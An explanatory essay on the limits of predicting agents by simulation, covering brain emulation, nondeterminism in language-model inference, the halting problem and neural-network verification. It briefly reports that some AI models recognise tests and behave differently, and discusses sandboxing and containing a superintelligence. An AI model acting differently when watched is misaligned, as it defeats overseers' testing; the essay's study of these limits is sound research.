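# How far simulation can go in predicting the behaviour of other agents

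## What it means to predict an agent by simulating it

Simulation is one way to predict what an agent will do. The predictor puts a copy of the agent, or a model that behaves like it, in the situation in question and watches what happens. Game theorists imagine players doing this to one another, and AI developers do it when they run a new model through thousands of trial conversations before releasing it. Philosophers have long argued about a more extreme case, in which a mind with perfect knowledge foresees every human choice. How far the method can go depends on the kind of agent, what the predictor wants to know and the predictor's own position.

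### Agents, programs and states

An agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions. People, chess programs, and AI models that answer questions or operate computers are all agents. The predictor is the person or system that tries to work out in advance what an agent will do, and that agent is the target.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more strictly and counts only systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm qualifies because it would set a different price if its customers' tastes changed. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe. Nor does a thermostat on its own, because it would go on switching the heater as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The same is true of most AI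 models after training, when their internal settings no longer change. This strict definition suits the paper's purpose of detecting goals, but it suits prediction less well, because people need to forecast the behaviour of a model that millions use even if its settings are frozen.

*Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats the standard textbook distinction between an agent's function and its program. The agent function is an abstract table that lists an action for every possible history of perceptions. The agent program produces those actions in a physical system. Two pocket calculators with different chips have different programs but the same function. A predictor who only wants to know what an agent will do can therefore, in principle, use any program with the same function, including one that needs less computation.

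An agent's state is everything inside it at a given moment, apart from its program, that affects what it does next. A chatbot's state includes the conversation so far. A person's state includes their memories, their mood and how rested they are, and "program" is just a convenient word for whatever their brain does with these.

The Turing machine is computer science's standard model of programs and states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it as an imaginary computer with a finite list of rules and an endless tape of squares. At each step, the machine's current internal state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute anything that any computer can, so a limit proved for Turing machines holds for every program an agent might run.

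### Copying, modelling and reasoning about goals

Exact simulation means running a copy of the target's own decision process, step by step, on the same inputs. An approximate model is a different process, built to give the same outputs most of the time and usually requiring less computation. A predictor can also do without a copy or model of the agent's workings, and ask what a sensible agent with the same goals would do.

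In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting behaviour. An opponent who knows the computer's program can follow its instructions to work out its next move, and the prediction will be right unless the machine breaks down. Tracing the electricity through the circuits would predict breakdowns too, but there are far too many physical details for anyone to calculate. Both methods are essentially exact simulation, at different levels of detail. The third method ignores the machine's internal workings. The opponent assumes that the computer is well designed to win, works out the best move available to it and expects that move. People usually predict each other this way, and they predict mice this way too, expecting a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another to go for the cheese.

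Reasoning about goals takes little effort, but it can fail in several ways. The computer may have a weakness that its designers missed, in which case it will not play the best move. Several moves may be equally good, so that its goal does not determine which one it will play. The opponent trying to predict the computer may also be the weaker player and unable to find the best move. This is a problem because the other methods are hardest to use on the strongest machines. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to follow step by step.

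Dennett's scheme has no separate place for approximate models, but weather forecasters were using something like one a century ago. The British Met Office kept an index of old weather maps, and forecasters would look for one that resembled the current map and see what had happened next. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson wanted to calculate the weather from the laws of physics instead. *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, a historical chapter named after Richardson's 1922 book, quotes the objection that astronomers do not compile their tables by assuming that the sky repeats itself, so forecasters should not assume that the weather does. Someone predicting an agent faces much the same choice between relying on past cases and modelling the mechanism. A bank relies on past cases when it refuses a loan because similar customers failed to repay.

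Richardson's method was still approximate in the present sense, because it divided the atmosphere into more than ten thousand columns of air and described each with a limited set of numbers. The real atmosphere has no such columns. A computer program, however, already consists of separate steps, so a second computer can carry out the same ones.

### What counts as a correct prediction

A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its program, state and input are the same, while a random agent may not. But any random agent can be described as a deterministic one that also takes random numbers as input. In the formal treatment that Kenton and colleagues use, a decision rule is a fixed function of the available information and a source of randomness. Chatbots commonly work this way. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws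 one at random. With the same random numbers, the chatbot produces the same text again, barring small irregularities in the hardware.

A correct prediction of a deterministic agent states what it will do. If an agent acts randomly and the predictor cannot see the source of the randomness, the predictor can at best get the probabilities right. For example, if a footballer shoots 60% of penalties to the left, a predictor who says "60% left" is correct even if the next ball goes right. It takes many kicks to distinguish this predictor from one who says 50%. Over a thousand kicks, the first expects about 600 to the left and the second about 500, give or take 30 or so.

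A predictor also has to get the probabilities right for each particular situation, not just on average. Suppose the footballer shoots left 90% of the time when the goalkeeper leans right and 30% of the time otherwise, and goalkeepers lean right on half of all penalties. The overall figure is still 60%. A predictor who says 60% every time will be right about the long-run frequency but will miss how much this player's shot depends on the goalkeeper.

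People also give probabilities for outcomes that involve no randomness. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902) gives the example of three urns, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. The chance that a ball from the third urn is black is one third. It rises to one half once we learn that the first urn holds white balls, and to certainty if the second does too, although the contents of the third urn never change. Many forecasts about agents are of this kind. The agent's program and state already settle its choice, and the probability measures what the predictor doesn't know. More information can improve such a forecast until the predictor knows what the agent will do. If the agent is truly random, even a predictor with a perfect copy of its program and state can only give odds.

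### Four questions about an agent

The simplest question about an agent is what it will do on one particular input, such as whether a colleague will agree to swap Friday's shift, or what a coding assistant will write given a particular bug report. If the agent is deterministic, running a faithful copy once on that input gives the answer.

Predicting how often the agent will do X is harder. A shopkeeper may want to know how often a regular customer will return orders. A company about to release a chatbot may want to know in how many conversations per million it will give dangerous medical advice. One run is no longer enough, and the predictor also needs a fair idea of which inputs the agent will meet, because a chatbot that is harmless with office workers may do badly with frightened patients.

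A predictor may also want to know whether the agent will ever do X. An employer may wonder whether any pressure could make a trusted cashier steal from the till, and a developer may wonder whether any message could lead an AI system to delete a customer's files. To answer such a question, the predictor has to cover every possible input, or all future time. For programs in general the question is undecidable, meaning that no single method gives the right answer in every case.

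An agent may behave differently once it knows that someone is predicting it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine a voter who finds out, before a referendum, which way a forecaster expects them to vote. Because the forecast can now influence the vote, the forecaster needs a prediction that will still be true after the voter has heard it. This is impossible if the voter always does the opposite of what others expect, which creates the paradox in the title. An agent can also react without hearing a forecast, if it notices that somebody is watching. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some AI models can already tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

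### Three tests of a useful prediction

A useful prediction has to be accurate, arrive before the act, and cost less than it is worth. Richardson described the last two conditions when he hoped that people might some day "advance the computations faster than the weather advances" and spend less doing so than the information would save.

Richardson worked out a trial weather forecast by hand in France during the First World War, between journeys as an ambulance driver. He calculated how the air pressure over central Europe would change in six hours, and his answer was about a hundred times too large. The arithmetic probably took two years of spare time, by the estimate in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*. A staff of human calculators could have gone faster, but *Richardson's Forecast-factory* estimates that 204,800 people would have been needed just to keep pace with the weather over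 the whole globe. Running five times faster, to give the public a forecast in time, would have taken more than a million. Computers have since made the method routine.

The tests conflict, because a more detailed simulation is usually more accurate but also slower and more expensive to run. The accuracy needed depends on the use. A trader can get rich by being right 55% of the time about what other traders will do, while a hospital would want far better odds before letting a machine set drug doses unsupervised. For this reason, forecasters distinguish a forecast's accuracy from its usefulness. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, calls the match between forecasts and events "quality" and the benefit people get from acting on forecasts "value". For example, a perfectly accurate forecast of a chess opponent's next move has no value if it arrives after the move.

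### Predictors outside the world and inside it

The best-known picture of perfect prediction is Laplace's. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could do the necessary mathematics. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. It could predict human choices too, since Laplace thought even the freest will needs a motive to move it. He thought astronomy gave a faint idea of such a mind. Edmond Halley, for example, had correctly predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758.

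Halley could tell all of Europe about the comet without disturbing it in the least. People are not like that, and it makes a difference whether the predictor can touch what it predicts. Rummens and Cuypers put the distinction in terms of a deterministic universe, one in which a law-like function f turns the state U₀ at one time into exactly one state Uₜ at any later time:

Uₜ = f(U₀)

An external predictor stands outside this universe, knows U₀ and f, and works out the rest from them. Laplace's intelligence is an example. An embedded predictor, such as a person or a computer, is part of the universe, so its predictions are physical events that can affect what happens next. Someone might read a written prediction and act differently because of it, for example. Determinism alone therefore does not ensure that anyone inside the universe can predict its future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's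 *Causal Determinism* even calls determinism and prediction by finite agents logically unconnected, since parts of a world without strict laws could also be quite predictable.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw the same contrast in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. He affects it only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a detailed model of all of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so a full account of the world would have to include her own reasoning.

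Every real predictor is in Emmy's position with respect to the universe, but it can come close to Alexei's position with respect to some small part of it. A developer who runs an AI system in a sandbox, a closed test environment where nothing the system does affects the outside world, can hold a complete copy of the system, restart it at will and keep the results from reaching the system. This works as long as nothing leaks into or out of the sandbox and the system behaves there as it would elsewhere.

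### The steps of the task

Simulating an agent requires a copy of it, including its state. Getting that copy is limited physically by what anyone can measure or duplicate, and practically by what the agent's owner will let others see. Running the copy is limited by computation, since some processes may allow no shortcut, so the copy finishes no sooner than the original. Logic sets another limit when the question is whether the agent will ever do something.

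Without a copy of the agent, the predictor has to use an approximate model. Such a model is subject to the limits of statistics, because past behaviour is only a sample and the next situation may be unlike any in it. If the agent learns of the prediction, the problem is again a logical one, which a faster computer can't solve.

In practice, these limits occur together. A rival may be simulating the predictor in turn, or may decide by tossing a coin. The maker of a more capable successor cannot expect to work out each of its moves beforehand, and has to ask what they can know about it without predicting each one. A company testing an AI system before release has to worry both that the system will recognise the test and that the failures the company most wants to find are too rare to appear in any test it can afford.

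## Getting an exact copy of the agent and its state

Nobody knows how to copy a person's brain and its current state, and the laws of physics may rule out a perfect copy. An AI model is a computer file that anyone with access can copy, but running the same file twice on the same question often produces different answers.

### How small differences grow

A slightly inaccurate copy is still useful if its errors stay small, but in a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the system's large-scale behaviour. If the gap between a system and its copy doubles every minute, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the system itself in about 20 minutes. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten minutes, and adding another ten requires a further thousandfold increase in precision.

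The weather behaves this way, and the brain may too. A neuron fires when the signals reaching it add up to more than a threshold, so a minute change can matter if the total is already close. Firing also depends on channels in the cell's membrane that open and close to let sodium in. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that neuroscientists model this opening and closing as random, but do not know whether the randomness comes from quantum physics or from molecular details that nobody has measured. He also considered it an open question whether a change at one channel would take seconds, hours or days to affect what a person does.

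In classical physics, chaos is only a practical problem, because a predictor could in principle measure a system to any precision without disturbing it. One could imagine, for example, a swarm of microscopic robots that records every molecule in a brain. Quantum physics limits the precision of such measurements even in principle.

### The no-cloning theorem

The basic unit of quantum information is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two:

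α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

Measuring the qubit gives either 0, with probability |α|², or 1, with probability |β|², and the rest of the information about α and β is lost. A predictor therefore cannot learn the state of an unknown qubit by measuring it. According to the no-cloning theorem, no other physical process can duplicate the qubit either.

The proof is short. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what a process does to a combination is the same combination of what it does to the parts. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one that starts as |0⟩. It would have to leave |0⟩|0⟩ as it is and turn |1⟩|0⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Linearity then determines what it does to every other qubit:

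(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|0⟩ → α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

But two true copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

The machine's two qubits are true copies only if α or β is zero, in which case the original qubit was an ordinary 0 or 1. For a qubit with equal odds of 0 and 1, measurements of two true copies would disagree half the time, but measurements of the machine's two qubits would always match.

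The theorem applies only to unknown states. Someone who knows how a qubit was prepared can prepare another, and people can still copy ordinary information such as a text or a computer file. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to another place, but it destroys the original.

### Could a person be unpredictable even in probability?

Quantum randomness alone would not put people beyond prediction. Physicists can't say when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can calculate the exact odds, and the right odds are the most that any predictor can offer for a random agent. Aaronson asks whether some human choices could be unpredictable in a stronger sense, even to a predictor with unlimited technology. They would be subject to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where there is no agreed way to put a probability on something, such as whether humans will contact an alien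 civilisation within 500 years.

His argument begins with the quantum state of the universe at the Big Bang, which no known law determines. Some qubits, which he calls freebits, may have survived since then without leaving a trace in anything large enough to measure. A predictor could not work out the odds for a freebit from its history, and the no-cloning theorem would prevent it from making many copies to measure. If a freebit reached someone's brain and chaos amplified its effect, it might determine whether a neuron fired and, eventually, what the person chose. The predictor could not then give even the correct probability of that choice.

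Any of these steps could fail. Most particles that reach a brain have a source that a predictor could measure instead, just as someone can learn about a laser's light by examining the laser. The amplification must also be fast. Aaronson thinks a delay of ten seconds between the quantum event and the decision would be fine, but a year would make the connection absurd. He suggests that photons left over from the early universe might carry freebits, since they strike everyone all the time. But he points out that these photons set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so a qubit would have had to survive the hot period before that, and that a person deep in a mine would be shielded from them. He remains sceptical of the whole picture, and claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it.

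But the smallest brain structures that matter for thinking could be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem matters. A scanner could then record everything relevant and disturb only the noise at smaller scales, which a computer could replace with random numbers. Aaronson accepts that this is possible and treats it as a question for neuroscience. He also cites a review by the neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky, who doubts that microscopic fluctuations play a role in cognition but cannot rule out that quantum chance affects some choices.

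An extra butterfly might change whether a storm happens next year, but Aaronson expects it to have almost no effect on the storm's probability, because a good forecast already averages over a huge number of possible histories. He conjectures that brains could be different, since they seem to be poised between order and chaos. If the noise in a brain averages out as it does in the atmosphere, a copy that is accurate down to the neurons and their connections would still give the right probabilities for the agent's behaviour, which would be enough for most predictors.

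### What researchers have recorded and mapped

In practice, researchers are far from any limit that quantum physics may impose. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews attempts to build brain emulations, computer models that behave like a brain because they reproduce its internal workings. An emulation is thus the brain's version of an exact simulation. Building one involves recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its wiring and fitting a model to both. To map the wiring, researchers preserve the dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. An animal must therefore die before its brain can be copied in this way, which leaves no future behaviour to predict.

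This was the position in September 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at the same time | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half | About ten maps from individual worms |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | More than 70,000, about once a second | Whole brain imaged, tracing still being corrected |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Top third of the brain cell by cell, the whole brain only in coarser detail | Complete |
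| Mouse | About 70 million | Up to a million, about twice a second | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain |

The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. No one has recorded every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Some fly neurons fire more than 200 times a second, so a recording that takes one or two pictures a second misses most of what they do. In the mouse, there is the further problem that light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that anyone emulating a mouse will have to infer most of its brain activity from the wiring and chemistry.

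The fly model of Shiu and colleagues (2024) is among the most successful so far. (Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report.) It covers more than 127,000 neurons and has a single adjustable number, which sets the strength of all the connections. The team activated taste and touch neurons in the model, compared the results with experiments on real flies, and found that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. That is a high score for a model with so little tuning, but the predictions were about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, not what a particular fly will do next. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active.

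Worm models reproduce a little of the animal's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulated 136 of the worm's neurons together with a body and 96 muscles. Their virtual worm crawls towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag, but does not yet do the many other things worms do. Simeon and colleagues (2024) ignored the worm's neural wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, which let the networks predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. According to their scaling results, predicting nine times as many steps ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

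A predictor also needs a copy of the particular animal, because individuals differ. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50% of their synapses, the connections between neurons. Genetically identical flies have individual habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left. When Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast one zebrafish's brain activity, adding data from two other fish did not improve the forecasts, although a single attempt is weak evidence.

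Even a wiring map of the right individual would leave out part of its state. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on the others, for 23,433 pairs in total. The signals often did not follow the wiring, because neurons also influence each other with chemicals that travel outside the synapses. A faithful copy would have to include those chemicals, but the models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe mostly leave them out.

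### Why identical AI models give different answers

An AI model's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Weights are ordinary digital information, so the no-cloning theorem does not apply and they can be copied exactly. The owner may refuse to share them, but anyone can download the weights of many models.

The same weights do not guarantee the same output. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, rounding usually keeps the same prompt from producing the same text every time.

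Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. As a result, the order of an addition can change the answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in 2025, gives an extreme case:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

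In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is so small compared with the number it is added to. A language model adds up long lists of products for every token, and each sum can contain small errors of this kind.

The order of the additions changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at quiet and busy times. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the changing order to the many parts of a chip that work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation. It repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time, and it points out that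 running a language model hardly ever involves operations whose result depends on which part finishes first. If so, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would give exactly the same answers. But users cannot see each other's requests, so the result looks random to them.

Most of these errors have no effect, because the most likely token is usually far ahead of the second. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once a different token has been chosen, it becomes part of the model's input for later tokens, and the two answers can become completely different. Small differences grow in a similar way in chaotic physical systems, but here an error too small to change any token doesn't affect the text.

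Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the software to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were the same.

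The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the usual software. Someone who needs exact copies may well accept that delay, but a company serving millions of users has less reason to.

### Different chips and number formats

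A predictor's computer may also differ from the one that runs the original. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups that varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. Results varied most for a model trained to reason at length before answering. On 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a larger set of 500 problems, its accuracy varied by only about one point, so much of the 9-point variation was due to the small number of competition problems. When the team used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the variation on the competition problems disappeared.

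Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared LLM output on three types of Nvidia chip at temperature 0. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips. More precise arithmetic reduced this to about half a percent at most. They found that the share of tokens at risk falls in proportion to the size of the errors, so no level of precision guarantees identical text. Their method fixes the order of the additions in most of the model's calculations, which then give identical results on all three chips. In their tests, only one problem on one benchmark still produced different text, because of a part of the model they had not changed.

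The number format can change a model's output even on a single machine. The two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, round differently. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between them changed the answers to between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task, although repeated runs in the same format were identical. The models tested were all fairly small.

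A copy can be good enough to predict whether an agent's program will work even if it often fails to predict the program's exact text. When Du and colleagues had one model write short computer programs, the two formats produced exactly the same text in only 26.2% of cases, but the programs got the same result (pass or fail) in 97.6%. On school mathematics problems, however, changing the format changed whether the answer was right for 19% of the prompts.

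### The rest of an AI system's state

Besides the weights, the copy needs the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions that the developer adds before the user's message, and the conversation so far. Cooper and colleagues found that it is easy to miss a change in the prompt. The standard prompt for one of their models automatically includes the date, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, the later runs had a different prompt. For this reason alone, up to 37.6% of problems appeared to give different answers on different chips. The team then fixed the date for all its reported experiments.

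Many AI systems also keep a memory, such as notes about a user from earlier conversations. A copy without a note about the user's peanut allergy might recommend a peanut dish that the original would have avoided. If the assistant works on a computer, the copy also needs the same tools and files. When the original is about to edit a spreadsheet, the copy must have the same version, and when the original searches the web, the copy must get the same results. A predictor can save files in advance, but it has to guess what tomorrow's web pages will contain.

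When the temperature is above 0, the copy also needs the same random numbers as the original. The software generates them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed normally gives the same sequence. Yuan and colleagues warn that this is not always enough, because changing the order of the calculations can change which random numbers are used. Rounding can also shift a token's probability so that the same random number selects a different token. An engineer can record everything the copy needs, which nobody can do for a person. A complete record therefore includes the seed, the temperature, the number format, the type of chip, the software version and, unless the software corrects for it, the batch size.

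### Checking that a copy is faithful

The file is the easiest thing to check. A program can reduce a file of any size to a short code called a hash, and if two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. Cooper and colleagues also used hashes to test whether different chips do the same arithmetic. They generated a set of inputs once, ran the same calculations on each chip, and compared both the hashes of the results and the individual numbers.

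A broader test is to put the copy in the same state as the original in situations where the original's behaviour is on record, and see whether it does the same thing. The predictor should also run the original several times to see how often its own answers match. In the Feynman experiment the most common answer appeared in 7.8% of runs, so two randomly chosen runs would match less than 8% of the time. A perfect copy of the weights would do no better on the same server, so a failure to match word for word would not show that the copy was faulty.

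The point where a copy's text first differs from the original's can help to explain the difference. Cooper and colleagues found that a model's preferred token is typically at least 50 times as likely as the runner-up. Where ordinary 16-bit runs on different chips first diverged, the preferred token was typically only about 13% more likely. If the copy departs from the original at such a near-tie, rounding is the probable cause. If it departs where the original was almost certain, the predictor should look for something missing from the state, such as a line of the prompt.

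Brain emulations need similar tests, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no agreed standard for them. They want models to match an animal's behaviour and its response to interference, as well as its recorded brain activity. Shiu's team did some of this by silencing neurons in both the model and real flies. Interference is an important test because different combinations of settings can produce the same activity in a model, so a model with the wrong combination may match every existing recording but fail in a new situation. An AI copy that lacks the note about a peanut allergy will likewise pass every test until someone asks it about food.

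## What running the copy can establish, and how fast

If a predictor has a perfect copy of the agent, including its state, one run shows what the agent will do on one input. But that run may reveal little about other inputs and may finish too late to be useful.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten soon stops, while one that keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number runs for ever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

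The proof starts by supposing that someone has written such a program, H. Given a program P and an input x, H always finishes and reports correctly whether P halts on x. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes a program P as its input and follows two rules:

- If H reports that P halts when given its own code as input, run for ever.
- If H reports that P runs for ever on that input, stop.

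When D is run on its own code, it runs forever if H predicts that it halts, and halts if H predicts that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that refutes a supposed universal predictor by constructing a target that does the opposite of the prediction.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, but while it is still running, an observer generally can't tell whether it will ever stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of tiny Turing machines that run for a surprisingly long time. One with five working states, found in 1989, halts after 47,176,870 steps, so an observer who gave up after 47 million might have concluded that it never would. Another with six, found in 2010, takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. No computer could carry out that many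 steps one by one, so its discoverer must have used a shortcut to work out that it halts.

### Why no number of runs can rule something out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result from halting to almost everything a predictor might want to know. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no single method can determine for every program whether it has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written. For example, anyone can check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states by counting them.

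Suppose we hide any program's output and add a final line that prints "delete". The new program prints "delete" if and only if the original halts. A method that could always tell whether a program will ever print "delete" would therefore solve the halting problem.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether any message could make a coding assistant delete a customer's files. One test in which it deletes them is enough to show that such a message exists. Even after a million tests without a deletion, an untested message could still cause one. If messages can be of any length, there are infinitely many, so no finite number of tests can cover them all. Tests can still help to estimate statistically how rare the behaviour is.

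### Is containing a superintelligence uncomputable?

Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that people could never reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They imagined a checker, Harm(R, D), that reports whether a program R will harm humans when the state of the world is D. A control program would block R if the answer was yes and otherwise let it run.

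The paper then describes a program called HaltHarm, which runs a Turing machine T on an input I and, if T halts, runs a procedure that harms humans. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts, so a checker that could always tell whether it would do harm would solve the halting problem. The paper also assumes that a superintelligence could run any program that a Turing machine can, so a checker for the superintelligence would have to handle cases like this one. It concludes that containment is "in principle, impossible".

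The theorem is correct, but it shows only that no checker is right about every program. People may still be able to check a particular one. For example, a short proof can establish that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program is meant to close this gap. If one machine can run every program, the halting problem arises even for that single machine as its inputs vary. But its harmful acts would also have to depend on what those programs do. A web browser can run any program a web page contains, but a well-built one never lets that program delete the user's files, whatever it calculates.

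A program's behaviour can be undecidable over all possible inputs and still be easy to predict on almost every input it meets. So the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel do not imply that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably, although *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that they do.

Containment in the paper's sense is also very demanding, since the control program must let every harmless program run. A more cautious checker could block anything it failed to prove harmless within an hour. It would block HaltHarm whenever it could not determine what T would do, and if its proofs were sound, it would never let a harmful program through. But it would also block some harmless programs, and it would be worthless if those included most of the useful ones. The theorem does not show how many harmless programs would be blocked.

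### Time limits and built-in guarantees

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that developers can avoid the halting problem by building AI systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. Any question about its outputs for inputs of L bits is decidable, since a tester could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. For a message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, this would take 2⁸⁰⁰ runs, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, which is more than any computer will ever perform.

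The guarantee disappears when an agent runs a network in a loop until some condition is met. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks only four units wide can compute anything a Turing machine can if they run in a loop. Melo and colleagues would therefore add a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. Chatbot software already does something similar by cutting off answers that grow too long.

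Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite system is decidable but objects that AI systems may rewrite themselves. No general method can tell, from a proof that a system is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. But this theorem, too, only rules out a method that works for every system. On a computer with a fixed amount of memory, a program that rewrites its own code is still one finite system, because its code is part of the memory's contents. A developer could also demand a new proof before each rewrite takes effect. Gumbau Mezquita regards this approach as a sacrifice, because the system can no longer change itself freely.

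It is often easier to build an agent with a provable property than to prove something about an existing agent. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that inspects every output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. For example, if a drug pump's software caps every dose at 5 millilitres, its engineers can prove that no dose will exceed that limit, without predicting anything about the AI system that recommends the doses. But the cap doesn't let them prove that the pump will never harm a patient, because 4 millilitres may be too much for some people. The filter can enforce only what its designers know how to calculate, and Melo and colleagues call this the main difficulty in practice.

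### What formal verification can prove about neural networks

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every input in a given set, without running it on each one. A tool that verifies neural networks usually starts with a range for each input value, such as letting every pixel of a photo be slightly lighter or darker. It calculates a range that is sure to contain every possible value in the network's first layer, then repeats this for each layer through to the output. If everything in the final range is acceptable, the tool has proved the property for all those photos.

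The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones. If x lies between 0 and 1, a tool that treats the two terms of x − x separately will calculate a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. When the final range is too wide, the tool can split the inputs into smaller sets and try again. It can also search for a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

Tools for verifying neural networks compete in an annual contest. A typical problem is to determine whether small changes to a photo can alter what a network recognises, or whether a network that controls a drone will keep it stable. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe these problems in detail in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP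 2026)* that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time allowed, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its makers built in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

The best tool solved 94% of the problems, but researchers chose those problems for a contest, so the figure is weak evidence of how often verification would succeed elsewhere. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of the problems about it let only one pixel change. In the set of problems devoted to vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, the networks had at most 76,000 parameters. Some other problems included larger transformers, but no network had close to the many billions of parameters in a large language model.

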